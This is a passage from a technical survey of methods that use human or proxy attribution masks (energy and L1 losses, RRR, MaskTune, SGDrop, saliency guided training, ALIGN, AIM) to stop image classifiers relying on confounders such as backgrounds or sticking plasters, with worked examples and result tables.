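Here aⱼ⁺ is the attribution of pixel j when that attribution is positive, and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of positive attribution that lies inside the box. The loss is therefore −1 if all of the positive attribution is inside the box and 0 if all of it is outside.

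The older L1 loss compares the attribution map with the box pixel by pixel:

L1 loss = (1/N) Σⱼ |(1 − mⱼ) − aⱼ⁺ / max a⁺|

N is the number of pixels, and dividing by the largest attribution scales the map to the range 0 to 1. This loss is zero only if the attribution is at its maximum everywhere inside the box and zero everywhere outside it.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the object covers 20 of them. A tight box around the object covers 40 pixels, and a loose one covers 60. The table gives both losses for three attribution maps, each uniform over the area named.

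| Attribution covers | Energy, tight box | Energy, loose box | L1, tight box | L1, loose box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the object only | −1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| the whole tight box | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| the whole loose box | −0.67 | −1 | 0.20 | 0 |

A network that uses only the object already has the lowest possible energy loss with either box. But it can lower its L1 loss by giving weight to the background inside the box, and a looser box makes this worse.

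Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% and scored the resulting attribution maps against the original boxes. As the boxes grew, the scores barely changed under the energy loss but fell steadily under the L1 loss, as expected from the formulas. The energy loss also allows attributions to spread across the loose box, but they evidently did not, presumably because the object is usually the best evidence for its own label.

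Some test photographs had outlines as well as boxes. Rao and colleagues used the outlines to measure how much of the attribution inside a box lay on the object itself. This share was higher with the energy loss than with L1 for every network and layer they tested. They did not train any network on outlines, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by training on boxes instead.

The energy loss put the largest share of attribution inside the boxes, while L1 gave the best overlap between the attribution map and the box. B-cos networks, whose design allows each pixel's contribution to be calculated exactly, gave the best results at the input. One of them had 71.7% of its positive attribution inside the boxes and an F-score of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for an ordinary network.

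Better maps usually came with a somewhat lower F-score. A network that is not allowed to use a rider as evidence for a bicycle loses a clue that is as useful in the test photographs as in the training ones.

Few boxes were needed. With boxes on 1% of the PASCAL VOC training images (25 photographs), the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23.0 percentage points and the F-score fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the images did about as well as boxes on all of them. At 7 seconds per box and about three objects per photograph, labelling 25 photographs takes less than ten minutes. Rao and colleagues made the penalty about a hundred times stronger to compensate for the missing boxes.

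All of these scores describe attribution maps. To test reliance on a shortcut, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, in which every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. The test set also includes landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. They used boxes for 1% of the training images. The table shows percentage accuracy on the two combinations absent from training.

| Network and penalised layer | Test group | No boxes | Energy | L1 |
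|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | landbirds on water | 37.2 | 40.4 | 37.0 |
| B-cos, input | waterbirds on land | 43.4 | 56.1 | 51.1 |
| Ordinary, input | landbirds on water | 39.6 | 42.4 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary, input | waterbirds on land | 53.7 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Ordinary, last layer | landbirds on water | 39.6 | 56.1 | 57.1 |
| Ordinary, last layer | waterbirds on land | 53.7 | 60.7 | 55.4 |

Rao and colleagues treat waterbirds on land as the worst group and highlight the rise in accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%. But the B-cos network did even worse on landbirds on water, where the energy loss added only 3 points. The ordinary network benefited more when the energy loss was applied at the last layer. Its accuracy in the true worst group rose from 39.6% to 56.1%, although this result varied by 7 points between runs. Applied at the input layer, the energy loss made the same network worse on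 waterbirds on land. So boxes on 1% of the images can reduce reliance on a background, but the gain depends heavily on which attribution the loss constrains.

### Which errors in a mask do harm

Ghitu and colleagues deliberately damaged their masks on Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM by enlarging some, shrinking others, shifting others slightly and moving others far from the decoy. Enlarging the masks harmed R4 most, and shrinking them did very little harm. Shifting and moving them also lowered accuracy, particularly on Decoy DERM, where the masks are larger.

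Enlarging the annotations did harm here but not in Rao and colleagues' study, which used the energy loss, because the two studies mark opposite regions. Rao and colleagues' boxes mark the relevant region, so enlarging a box leaves some irrelevant pixels unpenalised, which did little harm in either study. Ghitu and colleagues' masks mark the irrelevant region, so enlarging a mask penalises part of the digit or lesion. Only Ghitu and colleagues tested the effect of penalising this evidence, and it is the source of the harm.

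Annotators should therefore leave doubtful pixels out of the irrelevant region. A box around an object can extend slightly past the object's edge, but a box over a confounder should stay slightly inside the confounder's edge. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the quality of masks matters more than their number. If quality mainly means not applying the penalty to the evidence, annotators don't need to draw outlines that take 79 seconds each.

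A loose box around a lesion, however, can include part of a sticking plaster, which often lies close by. The energy loss then gives the network no reason to ignore that part. A confounder mask that is too small also leaves some of the confounder unpenalised. Shrinking the mask did surprisingly little harm on Decoy MNIST, where any pixel of the square reveals the digit. Relying on this would be risky when the network can recognise the confounder from a fragment, such as one letter of a hospital tag.

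### Correcting explanations instead of drawing masks

The masks discussed so far require someone to know the confounder in advance. In explanatory interactive learning, Schramowski and colleagues instead have an expert correct the model's mistakes during training. The model picks an example, predicts its label and shows the expert an attribution map. If the label is wrong, the expert corrects it. If the label is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, the expert marks the part that should not count. Training then continues with the correction, and the cycle repeats.

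A correction can serve as a mask for a penalty such as RRR. It can also be used to make counterexamples, which are copies of the image that keep the same label but have the marked part randomised or replaced. Counterexamples work with any classifier, including one without gradients.

Schramowski and colleagues tested counterexamples and RRR on a version of Decoy Fashion-MNIST. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training image, and 85% with either three counterexamples per image or RRR. These figures are a best case because the user feedback was simulated and always correct and complete. The gains also required a correction for every training image, which no expert would have time to give.

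The sugar beet leaves are a better example of how to save an expert's time. A plant biologist looked at the network's predictions and attribution maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. That one decision determined the masks for the whole dataset, because separating a leaf from the agar around it takes no biological knowledge.

Penalising Grad-CAM values over the background lowered accuracy on the original hyperspectral test images from 99% to 95%, as one would expect if the network had lost a shortcut that still worked there. When the background was painted over, the penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 87% for one fill colour and from 50% to 82% for the other. The penalty was less successful for a network that used ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried different settings but could not make that network ignore the background completely,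 perhaps because three colour channels carry too little information about the disease.

An expert can correct only what the attribution map shows, and one round may not be enough. Ghitu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Li and colleagues in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. In the ISIC images, the rulers remained a cue after training had penalised the patches, so someone should look at the maps again after each correction. Schramowski and colleagues describe the number of rounds needed as an open question.

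### Labelling a network's features once per class

An expert's decision can cover thousands of images if they all share a background. For more varied images, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people to label a network's features instead of the images. A feature here is one of the 2,048 units in the layer just before the output. Singla and Feizi used a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, because the units of such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise, such as water or a bird's head.

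They chose 232 ImageNet classes. For each class, they ranked the features by average activation multiplied by the weight connecting the feature to the class, and kept the top five. This gave 1,160 features to label.

Crowd workers saw the five images that activated a feature most strongly, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images that an algorithm had altered to exaggerate whatever the feature detects. They then decided whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each feature, and by majority vote they labelled 1,000 features as core and 160 as spurious.

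Singla and Feizi then extended each label to the 65 training images of the class that activated the feature most. They used the feature's activation map in each image as a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1. The dataset has 52,521 images. To check the extension, they asked workers to compare the strongest and weakest of the 65 images for each spurious feature. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing.

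The labelling and the check together took 6,600 judgements. Drawing one outline in each of the 52,521 images would take about 1,150 hours at 79 seconds each. Labelling features is therefore faster if a judgement takes less than about ten minutes.

The masks are cruder than outlines. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the masks may miss part of a spurious region. They can also cover too much, which is more harmful. In one of their examples, the heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and only the exaggerated image shows that the feature detects wires. If that heatmap were used to mark an irrelevant region, the network would be penalised for relying on the cougar. The check with workers would not catch this, because it tests whether the heatmaps are consistent, not whether their edges are right.

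Five features per class are also too few to find every shortcut. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so more would probably appear further down the list.

The method can still find shortcuts that nobody would have thought to mask. An ordinary network classified 95.4% of drake images correctly. When Singla and Feizi added mild noise to a spurious region, such as the water, accuracy dropped by at least 41.5 points. The same noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

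### When annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. When Bearman and colleagues asked workers for one point per category, 7.2% of the points landed on something else. The figure rose to 14.8% when they asked for a point on every object, and the workers also missed 7.9% of the objects. To catch careless workers, the researchers hid 10 images with known answers in each set of 50 and required at least 8 correct. Such checks raise the cost of each useful mark by a quarter.

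Annotators also disagree about what counts as an object. Many of the clicks counted as errors were on small or blurry objects that the reference outlines had left out. A majority vote, as in Salient ImageNet, settles such cases but discards the information that they were doubtful.

Averaging the annotators' masks keeps that information. If three of five people mark a pixel as irrelevant, the mask has a value of 0.6 there. RRR multiplies the gradient by the mask before squaring, so this pixel gets 36% of the full penalty. Penalising only the pixels that everyone marked is more cautious, because the penalty is then less likely to fall on evidence.

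Neither rule helps when experts don't know what is relevant. Schramowski and colleagues point out that when a leaf is in the early stages of infection, even a specialist cannot be sure what a valid explanation would look like. It is safer to leave regions unmasked when their relevance is uncertain.

Annotators also need to know the task, because the same region can be relevant to one and irrelevant to another. When Rao and colleagues trained networks to tell land from water, the bird was the confounder, so they reversed their bird boxes. For the B-cos network, the energy loss raised worst-group accuracy on this task from 56.6% to 62.8%.

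### What a mask over locations cannot express

A mask marks a location, so it cannot single out confounders that have no location of their own, such as the digit colours in ColorMNIST or the scale at which a camera shows a lesion. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which heatmaps cannot display.

Hyperspectral images are a partial exception, because a mask can cover a range of wavelengths at every position. This is less useful in an ordinary photograph, which has only three colour channels, so masking one removes much more than the confounder.

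Annotators also cannot mask something that is missing. If a network uses the absence of a sticking plaster as a sign of cancer, they have nothing to mark in an image without a plaster.

Counterexamples can deal with both problems, because they require only a change that should not affect the label. An annotator who knows that colour is irrelevant can use software to recolour the digits without changing their labels. Software can also paste plasters into images of malignant lesions, to give the network examples of a combination that the ISIC data lack.

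## Proxy masks from the size of the model's own gradients

Several methods replace the human annotator's mask with a proxy made from the network's own gradients, which costs far less. Some penalise or hide the features with the largest gradients, which helps if the network learned the confounder first. Others suppress the features with the smallest gradients, which helps if the network has already found the right evidence.

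### Penalising the largest gradients

Alongside RRR, Ross and colleagues proposed find-another-explanation, a procedure for cases in which nobody knows the confounder. It starts with a network trained without masks. For each training example, it puts a 1 in the mask wherever the magnitude of the input gradient is at least 0.67 times the largest magnitude for that example. A second network then trains with the RRR loss and this mask, so it has to classify the examples without relying on the features that mattered most to the first network. Each later mask keeps the old entries and adds those where the latest network's gradients are largest. The procedure ends when accuracy falls or the attributions stop changing.

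A cutoff of 0.67 usually selected 2% to 5% of the gradient entries. In a 28 × 28 image that is about 16 to 39 pixels, enough to cover the 16-pixel square in Decoy MNIST. On that dataset, one round of masking restored test accuracy to the level of plain MNIST without anyone marking the squares by hand.

Later rounds were less reliable, and in some cases the last network went back to using the squares, possibly because the masks only grow, and once they cover much of the digit as well as the square, the penalty no longer favours the digit. Results also became erratic when the penalty was a few orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy.

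On Iris-Cancer, where flower measurements reveal the class of a tumour, the first network relied heavily on the flowers. Later networks had smaller gradients for the flowers, lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. On the toy images with two valid rules, the first network learned the corner rule and the second learned the top-row rule. A third network had noisy attributions and low accuracy, as one would expect when no valid rule is left. Ross and colleagues caution that the low accuracy may be misleading, because they had to raise the penalty strength from 1,000 to 1,000,000 for that network.

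They also tried the procedure on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts, where the task was to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. An ordinary network was 94% accurate. It used some sensible cues, such as "church" for Christianity, and others that were not, such as "edu", a common ending of email addresses, for atheism. The most important words changed from round to round and mostly remained plausible. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

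The procedure produces a series of networks, and an expert still has to choose one. *AIM* (2025) makes the same criticism and describes a method in which the network learns its own masks, partly to avoid expert selection. Accuracy on confounded validation data cannot replace the expert, because on Iris-Cancer the first network would probably have scored highest.

The expert's work therefore shifts from drawing masks to inspecting networks. An expert who looked at 100 attribution maps from each of four networks would make 400 judgements, whereas masking every patch in the ISIC images would take roughly 9,700 boxes. Ross and colleagues suggest starting with the examples on which the networks disagree, which could reduce the work further. But the expert has to recognise the confounder in a heatmap, and the series may not contain a good network.

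### Hiding the strongest features

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) avoids the choice by adjusting a single network. It trains the network in the ordinary way, computes a variant of Grad-CAM for every training image, and blacks out the pixels whose scores are more than two standard deviations above that image's average. The network then trains for one more pass on the altered images, at a low learning rate. Longer training made the network lose useful features.

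They reason that training tends to find the simplest rule that fits the labels, and that a confounder is often simpler than the intended evidence. The green of a pasture, for example, is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. They acknowledge that the method hides the first clues whether or not those clues are spurious. Even without a confounder, a network may rely on a cow's ears or the texture of its skin.

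Unlike most work on gradient-based masks, *MaskTune* tests known confounders. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can use gender to predict hair colour. The method raised accuracy in the worst group from 47.2% with ordinary training to 78.0%, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. The best of the methods that used group labels only to choose their settings reached 83.2% in the worst group.

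On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.8% to 86.4%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had also cleaned the data by removing images that contained both types of bird and correcting wrong labels. This cleaning may have mattered more, since earlier work had reported only 60% for ordinary training on the uncleaned data.

They also propose keeping both the original and the adjusted network, and refusing to answer when the product of their probabilities is low. With about 10% of CIFAR-10 images refused, the error on the rest was 4.7%, compared with 6.5% when refusing images based on a single network's confidence. This could suit a clinic where a doctor can take the doubtful cases, although it again requires an expert's time.

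In *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) found that Grad-CAM maps shrank from whole objects to small details during training, while the gap between training and test accuracy grew. To counter this, they use saliency-guided dropout (SGDrop), which hides the strongest features throughout training. Ordinary dropout sets a random 20% to 70% of a layer's values to zero, whereas SGDrop removes only the most influential 1%. In VGG-16, that is about 250 of the 25,000 values that the convolutional layers pass to the classifier.

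To find them, SGDrop multiplies each value by the gradient of the correct class's score and keeps the positive results. A slowly updated copy of the network does this calculation, which makes training more stable. The loss is the cross-entropy computed from the remaining 99% of the values.

On Imagenette, a set of about 10,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, SGDrop raised VGG-16's accuracy from 67.2% to 81.0% and ResNet-50's from 75.0% to 77.5%. On the full ImageNet, it helped VGG-16 but made no significant difference to ResNet-50. The share of values to drop has to be chosen carefully, because VGG-16 scored only 18.3% on Imagenette when SGDrop removed 5% of them.

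The attribution maps became much broader. The area with at least half the maximum attribution grew from 1% to 14% of the image. But a broad map is not necessarily correct, since a network that uses both the lesion and the patch has a broader map than one that uses the lesion alone. Bertoin and colleagues did not test SGDrop on a known confounder.

### Suppressing the smallest gradients

Saliency guided training takes the opposite direction. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, present it as an alternative to RRR that needs no annotations. At each training step, the method ranks the pixels of an image by gradient and replaces the lowest 50% with random values. The network then processes both versions, and the loss is

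loss = cross-entropy at x + λ · KL(output at x ‖ output at x̃)

Here x̃ is the altered image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when the class probabilities P and Q are the same. Ismail and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked in all their experiments. For text, they replaced between 60% and 80% of the words, each with the nearest preceding word that had a large gradient. The published formula sorts gradients by signed value, so an implementation needs to ensure that large negative gradients do not count as small.

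Accuracy changed little, from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST, from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 96.9% on photographs of birds. The main benefit was cleaner attribution maps. When Ismail and colleagues deleted MNIST pixels in order of gradient, accuracy fell faster than for an ordinary network, so the gradients showed more accurately which pixels the network used.

That result concerns fidelity. A network that used only a sticking plaster could pass the same test, because deleting the plaster would ruin its accuracy. Ismail and colleagues argue that irrelevant features should have gradients close to zero, but gradients can show only which features are irrelevant to the network, and a network may rely on a confounder that is irrelevant to the task.

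The method is also slow. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took about 118 passes of 24 seconds each, or 47 minutes. Saliency guided training took 124 passes of 75 seconds each, or 155 minutes, and needed twice the memory.

*SMOOT* (Karkehabadi, Homayoun and Sasan, 2023) varies the masked share from image to image. The share starts at 50% and can move between 20% and 80%. After each pass, the method measures how masking has changed the network's highest class probability and, with less weight, the next few probabilities. The share rises if the weighted change is positive and falls if it is negative. The highest probability need not belong to the correct class, so this rule follows the network's confidence rather than its accuracy. The loss is the same as in saliency guided training.

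The table shows accuracies that Karkehabadi and colleagues reported in 2024. Caltech 101 is a set of photographs in 101 classes, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Saliency guided training | SMOOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 | 99.35 | 99.40 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.60 | 93.35 | 93.65 |
| Caltech 101 | 94.15 | 94.50 | 95.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.65 | 96.05 | 96.35 |
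| CIFAR-100 | 75.75 | 78.10 | 79.65 |

The gains are small except on CIFAR-100, and none of these datasets has a known confounder. Saliency guided training was less consistent in tests by Bertoin and colleagues. With VGG-16, it lowered accuracy on Imagenette from 67.2% to 62.7% but raised it on RESISC45, a set of aerial scenes, from 59.3% to 67.5%.

An experiment that motivated SMOOT counts against the assumption behind it. Karkehabadi and colleagues masked pixels in CIFAR-10 test images, starting with those that had the largest gradients, and expected accuracy to fall steadily. For 16% of the images, it rose at first. They suggest that the network had been relying on irrelevant pixels outside the object. If so, the largest gradients marked the wrong pixels, and SMOOT would preserve those pixels because it changes how many to mask but still starts with the smallest gradients. Hong, Chen and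 colleagues likewise warned in *From Attribution to Action* (2026) that saliency guided training and SMOOT could rely on meaningless regions.

### A core feature and a confounder

A small example shows when each approach works. Let x₁ be 1 for a lesion with a regular border and −1 for an irregular one. Let x₂ be 1 if a patch is in view and −1 if not. In the training data, both features are 1 for every benign lesion and −1 for every malignant one. A logistic model computes the score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for "benign", so the size of each feature's gradient is proportional to the size of its weight. Saliency guided training masks half of the features, which here means one.

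| Border weight | Patch weight | Find-another-explanation | Saliency guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | penalises the patch, so the next model uses the border | randomises the border, so the model keeps the patch |
| 3 | 1 | penalises the border, so the next model uses the patch | randomises the patch, so the model keeps the border |
| 2.5 | 3 | penalises both | randomises the border, so the model keeps the patch |

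The model with weights of 1 on the border and 3 on the patch gives a benign lesion with a regular border and a patch a score of 4. Its probability of being benign is 0.982, and the cross-entropy is 0.018. If saliency guided training replaces the border value with −1, the score drops to 2 and the probability to 0.881. The KL term is then 0.073, for a total loss of 0.091. If the model ignored the border, the cross-entropy would rise to 0.049 but the KL term would be zero, so training can lower the total loss by giving up the only valid feature.

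The corresponding mistake occurs with find-another-explanation when the border has the larger weight. That mistake is easier to undo because an expert can still choose the original model from the series, whereas saliency guided training produces only one model.

With weights of 2.5 and 3, the ratio is 0.83, above the 0.67 cutoff, so find-another-explanation masks both features and leaves no unpenalised evidence. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018) presents toy datasets on which ordinary training also learns a dense mixture of the valid rules, and describes them as a challenge for find-another-explanation. A different procedure, local independence training, recovered the separate rules fairly well.

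Hiding a feature has a different effect from penalising it. Suppose we apply SGDrop directly to the two inputs, starting with a border weight of 1 and a patch weight of 3. SGDrop sets the patch value to zero, so training raises the border weight and leaves the patch weight unchanged. Once the border weight is larger, SGDrop hides the border and training raises the patch weight. The two weights end up roughly equal. For a malignant lesion with an irregular border and a patch, the original model gives a score of 2 and wrongly predicts "benign" with a probability of 0.88. With equal weights, the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5. The model still uses the patch, but relies on it less relative to the border.

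MaskTune has the same limitation in this example, because the loss does not push the patch's weight down when the patch is blacked out. In a deep network the features share weights, so the response to a hidden confounder can change, but the loss does not require it to shrink.

### Whether large gradients mark what the network uses

The logistic model is a favourable case because its gradients match its weights exactly. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested how well the gradients of neural networks identify useful pixels. They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient and made two new datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. They then trained a new network on each dataset and compared the accuracies.

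For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, ranking pixels by the gradients of a small fully connected network did no better than ranking them at random. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the top-ranked pixels were more useful.

These datasets don't show which pixels the original network used, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset that does. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half, top or bottom at random, and a meaningless pattern in the other. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

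Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because a gradient can be large at a location that matters only in other images. They also prove that it can happen in a simplified version of the data. A very wide network with one hidden layer has an optimal solution whose gradient is equally large at every location where the signal could appear, even though each image has a signal at only one.

Sticking plasters also vary in position, so leakage could affect a gradient-based mask for the ISIC images. The mask might cover skin where other images have a plaster, or miss part of the visible plaster. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks showed much less leakage, and their top-ranked pixels were consistently more useful. They would probably be a better source of proxy masks, but they take longer to train. Shah and colleagues did not test saliency guided training, which changes the gradients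 during training, so we can't tell from their results how much leakage remains with that method.

Of the methods in this section, find-another-explanation and MaskTune have the best evidence of working against confounders, but mainly on data where the confounder was easy to learn and highly predictive. The ISIC patches probably do not meet this condition, because they lowered the AUC of Rieger and colleagues' network by only about 0.01. If the largest gradients are on the lesion, penalising them would remove the evidence that the network should use.

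An expert could look at a few dozen attribution maps to decide which direction is safer. But if those maps show a confounder with a clear location, masking it directly is better than guessing what a large gradient means.

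## Proxy masks from the image or from another network

Researchers can mask a confounder directly without drawing it by hand in every image. A colour rule can find it, a segmentation network can outline the object beside it, or a model that handles images and text can locate what a person describes. These proxies differ mainly in how much a person still has to know about the task.

### A colour rule for sticking plasters

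Rieger and colleagues made masks for the patches in the ISIC images without annotators. They used the standard SLIC algorithm to divide each image into superpixels, which are small regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A patch usually forms its own superpixel because its colour differs from the rest of the image. They then averaged the colour of each superpixel, as red, green and blue values and as hue, saturation and brightness, and selected those whose average was far from the typical colour of light skin. They repeated the filtering for different attributes because one patch may stand out by its saturation and another by its hue.

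The masks were good enough for CDEP to improve slightly on ordinary training, but the rule that produced them would miss a beige plaster on light skin. Rieger and colleagues noticed that after training with CDEP, patches received less attribution when their colour was far from that of light skin. They suggest that the network identifies such patches more easily. Another possible explanation is that the rule missed some skin-coloured patches, so training never penalised attribution to them.

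On dark skin, the filter could select the skin itself. A dark brown lesion also differs from light skin, so too strict a threshold would include the lesion in the mask, which would do more harm than missing a patch. Looking through a hundred masks before training would take a few minutes and should reveal most such errors.

The rule only removes the need to draw masks by hand. Someone still had to notice the patches, decide they were irrelevant and know how their colours differ from skin. Rules work better for text, where matching a list of words such as "he" and "she" locates every occurrence exactly.

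### Segmentation without the label

Segment Anything (SAM), a segmentation network that Meta released in 2023, outlines objects in almost any photograph. It needs no colour rule, but it has no information about the label. In a photograph labelled "dog", it may outline the dog, the sofa and the rug without indicating which one the label refers to. Hong and colleagues show a photograph in which the segmentation mainly covers the dogs' surroundings. In other images, SAM's masks were fragmented or nearly empty.

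To measure the effect, they blurred everything outside the mask and tested trained classifiers on the altered images. An ordinary classifier scored 85.4% on unaltered photographs from PASCAL VOC and 80.8% on unaltered photographs from LabelMe. Blurring with SAM's masks lowered these scores to 80.0% and 75.1%. Blurring with masks from ALIGN, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, raised them slightly, to 85.9% and 81.1%.

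SAM's masks evidently removed something the classifier needed. But the comparison favours ALIGN, because its masks come from a network trained to preserve a classifier's confidence. A mask that kept a useful piece of background would also do well in this test. ALIGN's lead was smaller when four volunteers compared the two kinds of mask by eye. In the result that Hong and colleagues highlight, its masks won 149 comparisons and lost 115.

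### ALIGN: a second network that makes the masks

ALIGN trains two networks in turn. The classifier is a ResNet-18. The masker is a small convolutional network with three layers, which takes an image and produces a soft mask with values between 0 and 1. The loss for the masker is

masker loss = (1 − d)² + λ₁ · (area marked as relevant) + λ₂ · (differences between neighbouring mask values)

with d = p(x · (1 − m)) − p(x · m)

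Here p is the classifier's probability for the correct class. Multiplying the image by 1 − m keeps the relevant part, and multiplying it by m keeps the rest. The first term is smallest when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1 from the relevant part alone and 0 from the rest. The second term keeps the relevant area small, and the third keeps the mask smooth. Hong and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 1.

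The loss for the classifier also has three terms:

classifier loss = cross-entropy + λ₃ · (mismatch between the Grad-CAM map and 1 − m) + λ₄ · (blending term)

The mismatch is the pixel-wise binary cross-entropy. For the blending term, training mixes two images of the same class. The classifier has to recognise the mixture, and its Grad-CAM map for the mixture has to match the two images' separate maps mixed in the same way. The map should also be sparse.

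The classifier first trains alone for 200 iterations, because the masker can't learn anything useful from an untrained classifier. Training then runs for another 100 iterations and alternates between the two networks within each iteration, starting with the masker and keeping the other network fixed. The only annotations used are the image labels.

### Learned masks compared with fixed ones

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on eight sets of photographs. Four come from VLCS, which combines about 25,000 images in five classes from PASCAL VOC, LabelMe, Caltech 101 and SUN09. The other four come from Terra Incognita, which has about 11,000 photographs of wild animals taken by fixed cameras at four locations. When training and test images came from the same set, ALIGN had the highest accuracy of seven methods on six of the eight. The other methods included saliency guided training and SGDrop.

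They also replaced the learned mask with a SAM mask or with the brightness of each pixel, so that bright pixels counted as relevant. Besides accuracy and AUC, they report sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures of the attribution map that Hong and colleagues define in their appendix. Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted probability when only the highlighted region remains, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when that region is removed, so higher is better. If the probability is 0.90 for the whole image, 0.80 for the highlighted region alone and 0.30 without it, sufficiency is 0.10 and comprehensiveness is 0.60.

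The table shows on how many of the eight sets each mask improved on training with no mask.

| Measure | SAM mask | Pixel brightness | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| AUC | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sufficiency | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Hong and colleagues write that both fixed masks improve performance, but only sufficiency, which describes the attribution map, supports this for both. SAM masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight datasets, and brightness masks lowered it on four. Average accuracy was 82.8% without a mask, 82.1% with SAM, 82.4% with brightness and 84.2% with the learned mask. Brightness carries no information about where the object is, so a SAM mask that does no better is a poor proxy.

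The version without a mask keeps the blending term, so it differs slightly from ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training, SAM masks raised accuracy on five of the eight sets, but their average accuracy was lower. Many of these differences could be due to chance. Terra Incognita locations have about 550 test images on average, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points. The learned mask's largest gain over training without a mask, from 77.4% to 83.6% at one location, is much larger than that.

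A stricter test is to train on one dataset and test on another, because a background that helps in the first may reduce accuracy in the second. On VLCS, ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of the 12 train-test pairs. But its average gain over ordinary training was only 1.3 points, and it was less accurate than ordinary training in some pairs. For example, after training on SUN09, accuracy on Caltech 101 was 65.8% with ALIGN and 73.4% with ordinary training.

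Terra Incognita is the more relevant test of whether ALIGN removes a background shortcut, because each fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly. ALIGN had the highest accuracy in only 1 of the 12 pairs and the highest AUC in 6. Its average accuracy was 31.8%, barely above the 31.1% for ordinary training.

### Why a learned mask can keep the confounder

The masker learns which region makes the classifier confident. If the classifier relies on a confounder, that region includes the confounder.

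Suppose a logistic classifier has a weight of 1 on the lesion's border and 3 on the patch after its first 200 iterations. A benign lesion has a regular border and a patch, each with the value 1, and masking a feature sets it to 0. The table shows the first term of the masker's loss for three masks.

| Features marked as relevant | Probability from these features | Probability from the rest | (1 − d)² |
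|---|---|---|---|
| Border only | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.49 |
| Patch only | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Marking only the border gives the highest loss. Marking both the border and the patch gives the lowest, but doubles the relevant area. If the penalty for the extra area is more than 0.34, the masker does best by marking only the patch. The classifier's loss then pulls the Grad-CAM map towards the patch, which is the opposite of what a human mask would do. With the weights swapped, the same loss would favour the border. Saliency guided training has the same weakness.

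Hong and colleagues prove that a model whose output depends less on the background changes less when the background changes, and that leaving out relevant features cannot improve the best achievable accuracy on familiar data. Both results support using good masks, but they assume a mask that already separates the object from the background and do not show that the masker will find one. The experiments do not settle this either, because none of the eight datasets has a planted confounder.

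### AIM: masks inside the classifier

*AIM* also learns masks from image labels alone, but it puts them inside the classifier. A convolutional network processes an image in stages, each producing a coarser feature map than the one before. AIM adds a second pathway that runs back from the last stage towards earlier ones. At each stage of this pathway, a small network selects which positions in the feature map to keep and sets the others to zero. The final classification uses only the features that remain.

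Keeping or dropping a position is a yes-or-no decision, which ordinary gradients cannot pass through. AIM uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the scores for "keep" and "drop" and uses a smooth approximation of the choice to compute gradients. For data with strong confounders, the loss also includes a term for the mask's area:

area loss = (share of positions kept − τ)²

The target τ starts at 1, so that the network can use everything, and gradually falls to a value such as 0.25 or 0.35.

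The main test uses two versions of Waterbirds, the 100% version that Rao and colleagues used and a 95% version in which 5% of the training images show a bird on the wrong background. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the best variant of AIM on each network.

| Network | 95%, ordinary | 95%, with AIM | 100%, ordinary | 100%, with AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6 | 92.7 | 39.6 | 78.1 |
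| ResNet-50 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
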